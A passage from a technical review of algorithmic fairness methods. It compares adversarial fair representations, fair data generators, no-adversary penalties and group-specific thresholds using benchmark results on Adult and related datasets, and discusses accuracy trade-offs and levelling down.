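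More seriously, the proof assumes that the adversary in the third step is the best possible one. The confidence level accounts for bad luck in drawing the sample but not for a weak adversary. If FRG's adversary found a gap of 4 points and a stronger network could find 12, the certificate would be wrong however many people were in the test. Training a fresh adversary on the frozen encoder avoids the problem Elazar and Goldberg discovered, but it can't rule out a stronger adversary.

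Luo and colleagues also examined upper limits that do not need an optimal adversary, but found them too loose to be practical. FARE's certificate is easier to trust, although it is harder to obtain one that is useful.

FRG's guarantee also assumes that future people come from the same population as the test sample. Luo and colleagues' encoder, like LAFTR's, needs each person's S.

### Leakage does not prove that a classifier uses the attribute

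A representation can contain information that a particular classifier ignores. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, compared biased and balanced image classifiers to find out how often this happens. In one biased training set of 10,000 chest X-rays, 99.5% of the images with fluid around the lungs came from women, and 99.5% of those without it came from men. The balanced set had equal numbers of images for all four combinations of sex and diagnosis. They also compared classifiers that predict hair colour from faces, with gender as S, and Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, with sex as S.

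On balanced test data, the biased classifiers did considerably worse on their weakest group, especially for faces and chest X-rays. Yet a linear attacker could recover S from the last hidden layer of either kind of classifier:

| Images and network | Attacker's AUC, biased classifier | Attacker's AUC, balanced classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, ResNet50 | 0.982 | 0.972 |
| Faces, InceptionV3 | 0.944 | 0.942 |
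| Chest X-rays, ResNet50 | 0.924 | 0.909 |
| Chest X-rays, InceptionV3 | 0.877 | 0.758 |
| Brain scans, ResNet50 | 0.793 | 0.756 |

Except in the fourth row, the figures are too similar for anyone to reliably identify the biased classifier from its leakage. Removing the direction that encoded S from the biased classifiers' features also did not change their performance.

Achara and colleagues propose a different test, OSCAR, which examines what parts of an image a classifier relies on. It produces three rankings of the image's regions, by their importance to the classifier under test, to a model trained to predict S, and to a balanced classifier. If the first two rankings resemble each other more than the third can explain, the classifier under test is probably using cues related to S. For the biased classifiers, the correlation that remained after accounting for the third ranking was between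 0.76 and 0.97, and it fell as the training data became more balanced. This evidence is only correlational. The method also needs images that line up with one another, so it would not work on a table of loan applicants.

The objection is sound for an organisation that controls its only classifier. Such an organisation should measure the classifier's parity gap and error rates directly, and not treat leakage from a hidden layer as proof of discrimination.

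This argument is much weaker when an organisation gives the representation to others. A hospital that promises to hide chest tubes has broken its promise if a recipient can detect them, even if no diagnosis depends on them. A vendor that promises fairness for every later classifier has to consider customers whose classifiers use the leaked information, perhaps without the customers' knowledge.

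## What accuracy is lost, and how simpler methods compare

Hiding a sensitive attribute more thoroughly usually makes the data less useful. Studies often report this tradeoff as one accuracy figure and one parity gap, which isn't enough to compare methods. Suppose one method is 84% accurate with a gap of 10 points, and another is 82% accurate with a gap of 4. Comparing them requires also running the first method at a gap of about 4. It is the better method if its accuracy there stays above 82%.

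### Comparing whole curves

A team can make this comparison by training each method with many values of the fairness weight λ and several random seeds per value. It then plots each run's accuracy against its parity gap, measuring both on data from real people that was not used in training. The team discards any run that is less accurate and has a larger gap than another run, and the remaining runs form the method's trade-off curve. The team should select these runs on validation data and plot their results on test data, because otherwise the curve will consist of the runs that benefited most from chance.

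Xu and Zhang drew such a curve for FairGAN, with λ between 0 and 2. As λ rose, the gap on real people fell and accuracy declined only slightly. These are averages, though, and FairGAN's results varied a lot from one generated dataset to the next. Panagiotou and colleagues left out TabFairGAN's curves for two of their six datasets, because on those two it produced a larger gap than training on real data did.

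There is also a very cheap competitor that every method should beat. Take an ordinary classifier with accuracy a and gap g, and apply it to a randomly chosen share q of applicants. Give everyone else the commoner outcome, which is right for a share m of people. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = qa + (1-q)m, \qquad \text{gap} = qg$$

When trained on the real Adult data, Xu and Zhang's linear classifier had an accuracy of 84.7% and a gap of 0.178. Using it for a random 26% of people and predicting the most common label for everyone else would cut the gap to 0.046, the same as FairGAN's, with an accuracy of 78.3%. FairGAN did clearly better, at 82.2%. In TabFairGAN's test on Adult, accuracy was 77.3% at a gap of 0.082. If the decision tree in that test had a gap near the labels' 0.195 when trained on real data, the same random mixing would have been more accurate, at about 78.4%.

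### What a lost point is worth

Always predicting "low income" is right for about 76% of people in Adult. FairGAN's fall from 84.7% to 82.2% therefore gives up

$$\frac{0.847-0.822}{0.847-0.761} \approx 29\%$$

of what the classifier had gained over that baseline. An ordinary GAN, with no adversary for sex, gives up 12%. So a bit less than half of FairGAN's loss comes from replacing real records with artificial ones, and the rest from making them fairer.

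The same correction shows when a method is fair because its predictions are useless. In *Achieving Causal Fairness through Generative Adversarial Networks*, the perfectly fair baseline had an accuracy of 76.15%, no better than always predicting the same outcome.

Losing a point of accuracy can mean much more or much less on other datasets. Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) trained an ordinary network on several of them for *FFB*, a large benchmark. The table compares the network's accuracy with the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome, estimated from the class ratios they list. ACSIncome is a newer dataset related to Adult.

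| Dataset | Commoner outcome | Ordinary network | Gain | Share of the gain in one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD census | 93.7% | 94.9% | 1.2 points | 81% |
| Bank marketing | 88.5% | 91.2% | 2.7 points | 37% |
| German Credit | 70.0% | 75.4% | 5.4 points | 18% |
| Adult | 75.2% | 85.4% | 10.2 points | 10% |
| ACSIncome | 58.8% | 82.3% | 23.5 points | 4% |

If a vendor promises to lose only one point of accuracy on data like the KDD census, the model may still have learned almost nothing, because always predicting the more common outcome already gives high accuracy. AUC is less vulnerable to this problem because constant predictions score 0.5 however common the outcome is.

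### One method, three sets of results

Three studies have run FairGAN on Adult, and their results differ considerably.

| | FairGAN's own test | CFGAN's test | DECAF's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns | 14, expanded into 57 yes/no columns | 11, each reduced to two values | 11, some continuous |
| Classifier | Linear support vector machine, without sex | Support vector machine | Neural network, with sex |
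| Usefulness, real data → FairGAN | Accuracy 84.7% → 82.2% | Accuracy 81.8% → 80.9% | AUC 0.807 → 0.766 |
| Share of the gain over a trivial prediction that was lost | 29% | 16% | 13% |
| Disparity, real data → FairGAN | Parity gap 0.178 → 0.046 | Total effect 0.194 → 0.002 | Parity gap 0.180 → 0.097 |
| Where the disparity was measured | Predictions about real people | The data | Predictions about real people |

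FairGAN removed 46%, 74% or 99% of the disparity, depending on the study. The 99% figure was measured on the artificial data, and earlier tests of fair generators found that much of a gap can return when a classifier is used on real people. The results also depend on how the researchers coded the columns. Reducing age or working hours to two values discards information about income, so the classifier in CFGAN's test started out less accurate and had less accuracy to lose.

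The 46% comes from *DECAF*, which used a neural network classifier that could take sex as an input. Switching the recorded sex changed the predictions by only 0.009 after training on FairGAN's data, so that input does not explain the remaining gap. One plausible reason is that a neural network can learn more complicated proxies for sex than a linear classifier can. The two teams may also have trained FairGAN differently. An ordinary GAN nearly matched real data in Xu and Zhang's test but had an AUC of only 0.567 in *DECAF*'s.

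The AUC of 0.807 on real data is low. Han and colleagues' ordinary network reached 0.91 on Adult, and boosted trees in Panagiotou and colleagues' comparison reached 0.926. Starting with a weak classifier makes the loss from any fairness method look smaller, because the classifier never used much of the information that the method removes.

An appendix to *DECAF* reports that deleting the sex column worked nearly as well as DECAF's conditional-fairness rule and better than FairGAN. The researchers deleted the column before training DECAF and applied none of its fairness rules. The resulting classifier had an AUC of 0.769 and a gap of 0.044. With the conditional-fairness rule, DECAF had the same AUC and a gap of 0.039. FairGAN's AUC was no higher, and its gap was much larger. Deletion achieved nothing in Kamiran and Calders' decision tree on Adult, so this result won't hold everywhere. But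 every comparison should include deletion as a baseline, since testing it takes only an afternoon.

### Independent benchmarks

Researchers have a reason to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, whereas benchmarks run every method under the same conditions. Han and colleagues' *FFB* (Fair Fairness Benchmark) covers 14 table and image datasets, with a further test on text, and took 45,079 training runs. The methods include LAFTR (the encoder by Madras and colleagues), a classifier with an adversary that receives only the classifier's predictions, and several penalties that need no adversary.

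With most methods, a heavier fairness weight λ gave a smaller gap and somewhat lower accuracy. The adversarial classifier was the exception, and its results were scattered with no consistent trade-off. Changing λ did not reliably move them in either direction, even though Han and colleagues used gradient reversal to make training more stable. A team using such a method can't set λ to get a chosen gap, so it has to train many models and pick one.

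LAFTR is adversarial too, but its fairness varied the least of all the methods during training, so an adversary alone is not enough to make a method erratic. LAFTR also reconstructs the original record and uses a different loss for its adversary. Either difference could help keep its fairness steady, but the benchmark did not test them separately.

On tabular and image data, every method's fairness varied more from run to run than its accuracy. Han and colleagues got steadier results by dividing the learning rate by 10 every 50 steps and stopping training once it fell below 0.00001.

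In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) object that *FFB* tuned its methods too little, which would hurt an unstable method most. Their benchmark tests LAFTR and other methods on seven image datasets, including faces and skin lesions. They tuned the ordinary model as carefully as the other methods. From many versions of it, they chose the one whose accuracies in the two groups came closest to the best that any version achieved for each group.

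Most of the fairness methods did not reliably beat this model on fairness and accuracy together. The optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights) and its learning rate clearly affected both fairness and accuracy. Data augmentation, which trains the model on altered copies of the pictures and needs no labels for S, gave the most reliable improvement. These results concern pictures and mainly the difference in accuracy between groups. They do not show that tuning could close a parity gap in lending data, where the recorded outcomes differ by group.

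Panagiotou and colleagues' 2025 comparison of methods for generating artificial tables included TabularARGN, another neural generator but without an adversary. It generates one column at a time and enforces fairness only when generating the outcome column. Averaged over the six datasets, it reduced the parity gap by 42% and AUC by 1.9%, close to the results of their own decision-tree method. Its AUC was higher than TabFairGAN's on all six datasets, but TabFairGAN had the smaller parity gap on three.

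### Penalties that need no adversary

In *FFB*, a penalty called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) had the best overall trade-off. It did particularly well on tables and less well on images. For every pair of people in a batch, HSIC compares how similar their predictions are with whether they belong to the same group, such as the same sex. The penalty is high if people in the same group tend to get similar predictions, and training lowers it along with the prediction loss.

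With two groups, HSIC is proportional to the square of another measure, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which researchers also apply to whole representations:

$$MMD^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(R,R') \mid \text{two men}] + \mathbb{E}[k(R,R') \mid \text{two women}] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(R,R') \mid \text{one of each}]$$

The function k measures how alike two representations are. A common choice is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between them, so identical representations score 1 and distant ones score almost 0.

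A linear critic failed in an earlier example because every man's representation was 0 and the women's were split evenly between −1 and +1. The similarity is 1 between two men, 0.57 on average between two women, and 0.61 between a man and a woman. The penalty is 1 + 0.57 − 2 × 0.61 = 0.35, so it detects the difference without training a second network.

Like the Wasserstein distance, MMD is almost zero when a tiny difference separates the sexes perfectly. In the earlier example of 0 for every man and 0.001 for every woman, MMD² is about 0.000001. An adversary could learn to magnify that difference, but the kernel k in the MMD penalty is fixed. An encoder trained with MMD therefore needs to be tested after training with the same attacks as any other encoder.

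Daniel Moyer and colleagues made a more fundamental case against adversaries in 2018. Because a weak adversary understates leakage, training against one drives down only a lower limit on what the representation R reveals about S. They proposed driving down an upper limit instead. If the encoder computes R from the record X alone, the information that R carries about S satisfies

$$I(R;S) = I(R;X) - I(R;X \mid S)$$

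The second term on the right is what R still tells somebody about the record once they know S. A decoder that receives both R and S and rebuilds X gives a lower limit on it. Hence

$$I(R;S) \le I(R;X) + \text{reconstruction loss given } R \text{ and } S - H(X \mid S)$$

The last term depends only on the data, so training can ignore it. The encoder learns to keep R short and leave out whatever the decoder can get from S. A poor decoder makes the limit too high, but the limit still holds.

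The argument is sound, but it is not a complete guarantee, because nobody knows the exact value of H(X | S) for real records. The team can lower the limit without knowing how much leakage is still possible. Luo and colleagues add that similar methods estimate their limits on the training data, so the estimates may not hold for new people.

More recent work supports the same conclusion. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) proposes encoders that need no adversary. Its reported results on Adult and similar datasets match or beat those of fair normalizing flows, and its encoders don't need a new applicant's S. One of them guarantees protection only against linear attackers, but it also performed well against deep networks.

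### Adjusting the thresholds afterwards

The simplest serious alternative is to train the most accurate classifier possible, which gives each applicant a score, and then pick a separate cut-off for each group so that error rates are equal across groups. This requires no change to the data or the training. Hardt and colleagues proposed this method in 2016, and hundreds of later papers claimed to improve on it.

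Cruz and Hardt tested those claims with 11,000 models in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023). In their main experiments, they aimed for equalized odds among four racial groups on five tasks from the American Community Survey, each with 0.6 to 2.3 million records. On each task they trained 1,000 models, 50 for each of 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method. They then took the model with the most accurate scores and adjusted only its thresholds. On every task, the adjusted model was at least as accurate as all the others at every level of fairness, within the margin of error.

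Cruz and Hardt blame two mistakes for the earlier claims. Researchers often compared an exactly fair set of thresholds with a rival method that was only approximately fair, and so had an easier task. They also gave the methods different underlying models, so a better learning algorithm could be mistaken for a better fairness method. Cruz and Hardt's remedy, "unprocessing", takes a model trained for fairness and resets its thresholds to maximise accuracy alone, which shows how good its scores are. On two of the five tasks, the most accurate scores came from a model trained on data from which correlations with race had been removed, so fairness methods can occasionally improve the scores themselves.

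Theory predicts much of this. If a classifier's scores are close to the best possible estimates of each person's chances, adjusting its thresholds gives close to the best possible accuracy under equalized odds. On large tables, the scores from boosted trees are probably close to those estimates.

Making error rates exactly equal can mean treating one group worse without helping the other. Suppose a lender's score approves 80% of the men who would repay and 70% of the women who would, along with 20% of those in each group who would not. If no cut-off gives better results for the women, the lender can equalise the rates only by making the men's decisions less accurate. It could pick one man in six at random, ignore his score and approve him with a probability of 20%. The men's rates would then fall to the women's 70% and 20%. In an example from Cruz and Hardt, allowing a difference of five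 points makes such random decisions unnecessary.

Their study did not include an adversarial method. It included Zemel and colleagues' 2013 clustering method, which lost a lot of accuracy, but Edwards and Storkey's adversary had already outperformed that method on the Adult dataset. The study also covered only equalized odds and tabular data. It is still strong evidence that a team with good scores should try thresholds first.

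The largest obstacle to using separate thresholds is practical, because they require every applicant's S, which an American lender usually can't ask for. An employer that treated identical records differently because of S would also risk a lawsuit.

### When it is still worth changing the data

Adjusting a classifier's thresholds corrects only that classifier. A statistics office that publishes a dataset can't control the classifiers that outsiders will build from it, and *DECAF* argues that they may not notice a bias or know how to remove it. Cleaning the data once places the responsibility on the organisation that holds the labels for S. An encoder that works without S also suits a company that may collect those labels from a sample of applicants but not from all of them. Adjusting thresholds doesn't help hide the attribute from people who receive the data.

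The advantage is smaller than it sounds when the generator corrects bias in only one outcome. *Towards Universal Debiasing for Language Models-based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) generated artificial versions of Adult and used them to predict income, with sex as S, and education, with race as S. Generators designed only for the first task, such as DECAF, were competitive on it, but their fairness did not carry over to the second. Data from the study's own generators, which are designed to protect every possible task, reduced bias on both and gave predictions about as good as those from a similar generator with no fairness mechanism. An organisation that already knows its data will serve one decision therefore has little reason to prefer the harder method.

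### Who bears the cost

A parity gap can close because the disadvantaged group does better, because the other group does worse, or both. It is called "levelling down" when the disadvantaged group gains nothing. Critics see a basic flaw in fairness measures that only compare groups, because such a measure can improve while everyone is served worse.

The evidence differs by type of data. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier studies of images and text in which fairness methods lowered performance for the better-off group, or for all groups, without helping the worst-off. It then tests eight methods on tabular data, including Zhang and colleagues' adversarial classifier, in 44 tasks built from five datasets. In these tests, the disadvantaged groups did gain. Among tasks with a single sensitive attribute, their rate of favourable predictions rose by a large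 amount in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, depending on the method, while the advantaged groups' rate fell by a large amount in 31.3% to 62.5%. The methods that improved fairness most also lowered the advantaged groups' rate most.

However, whether this counts as levelling down depends on what is being counted. Zhang and colleagues' published results for Adult, converted into rates for each sex, illustrate the difference:

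| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions | 7.1% | 10.6% | 17.4% | 17.9% |
| Predicted to have a high income | 8% | 12% | 25% | 22% |

Accuracy fell for both sexes, and more for women, while women received more favourable predictions and men received fewer. If a favourable prediction leads to a job interview, the change in favourable predictions is the relevant measure. If it leads to a loan, the extra approvals harm women who can't repay.

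Tan and colleagues propose a stricter standard, "fairness without harm". A method meets it only if no group has a higher error rate than it would with the well-tuned ordinary model. The adversarial classifier in the table fails the standard for both sexes. The standard makes sense in medicine, where a less accurate diagnosis for one group does not help another.

It is less convincing when the benefit is scarce. If a company has ten jobs, appointing one more woman means appointing one fewer man. This isn't levelling down, because the woman gains the job the man loses. The standard also treats the ordinary model's performance as something each group is entitled to. If the recorded labels are biased, some of the measured "harm" may be the correction of an error.

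Chen and colleagues tried to avoid the conflict by applying the best available method only to the disadvantaged group and keeping the ordinary classifier for everyone else. The disadvantaged group kept its gains, the other group lost nothing, and overall accuracy was about the same as when the method applied to everyone. The total rate of favourable predictions rose by 0.01 on average, or ten extra approvals per 1,000 applicants, which a lender might accept. But using a different classifier for each group has the same legal weakness as using separate thresholds, and the plan cannot work where the number of places is fixed.

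A team needs each group's error rates and selection rates before and after the change, whatever standard it adopts. It can't calculate these rates from overall accuracy and the parity gap alone.

### The trouble with relying on Adult

Much of the evidence for adversarial methods comes from Adult, a dataset that is old and uses an arbitrary income threshold. Results on Adult are also hard to compare across papers, because the papers prepare the columns and split the records differently. Han and colleagues found that the accuracies reported for it in five well-known fairness papers differ by up to 17 percentage points, which is more than the gap between a good classifier and one that predicts "low income" for everyone.

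Adult does at least have a clear disparity for a method to remove. Over ten runs, Han and colleagues' ordinary network had a parity gap between the sexes of 16.7 points, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Some of the datasets that researchers add to support their results on Adult have smaller gaps that vary more between runs. The gap between age groups in Bank marketing was 10.9 points with a standard deviation of 4.3, and the gap between the sexes in German Credit was 7.4 points with a standard deviation of 4.4. Han and colleagues advise against using either dataset for this purpose.

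Cruz and Hardt excluded German Credit because it has only 1,000 records, which date from the 1970s and are coded so that a person's sex can't be recovered. They also excluded COMPAS, citing biased measurements and columns that give away the outcome.

ACSIncome, which Ding and colleagues built to replace Adult, has about 1.6 million records in the version that Cruz and Hardt used. On a smaller version, Han and colleagues' ordinary network had a gap of 9.1 points between the sexes and was 23.5 points more accurate than a constant prediction. On Adult, the gap is nearly twice as large and the margin over a constant prediction is less than half as large, so methods may rank differently on the two datasets. Adult is still useful for checking that a new implementation reproduces published results. A team choosing a method should compare the candidates on its own records. The candidates should include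 an ordinary classifier, deletion of the sensitive column and, where the law permits, separate thresholds for each group.
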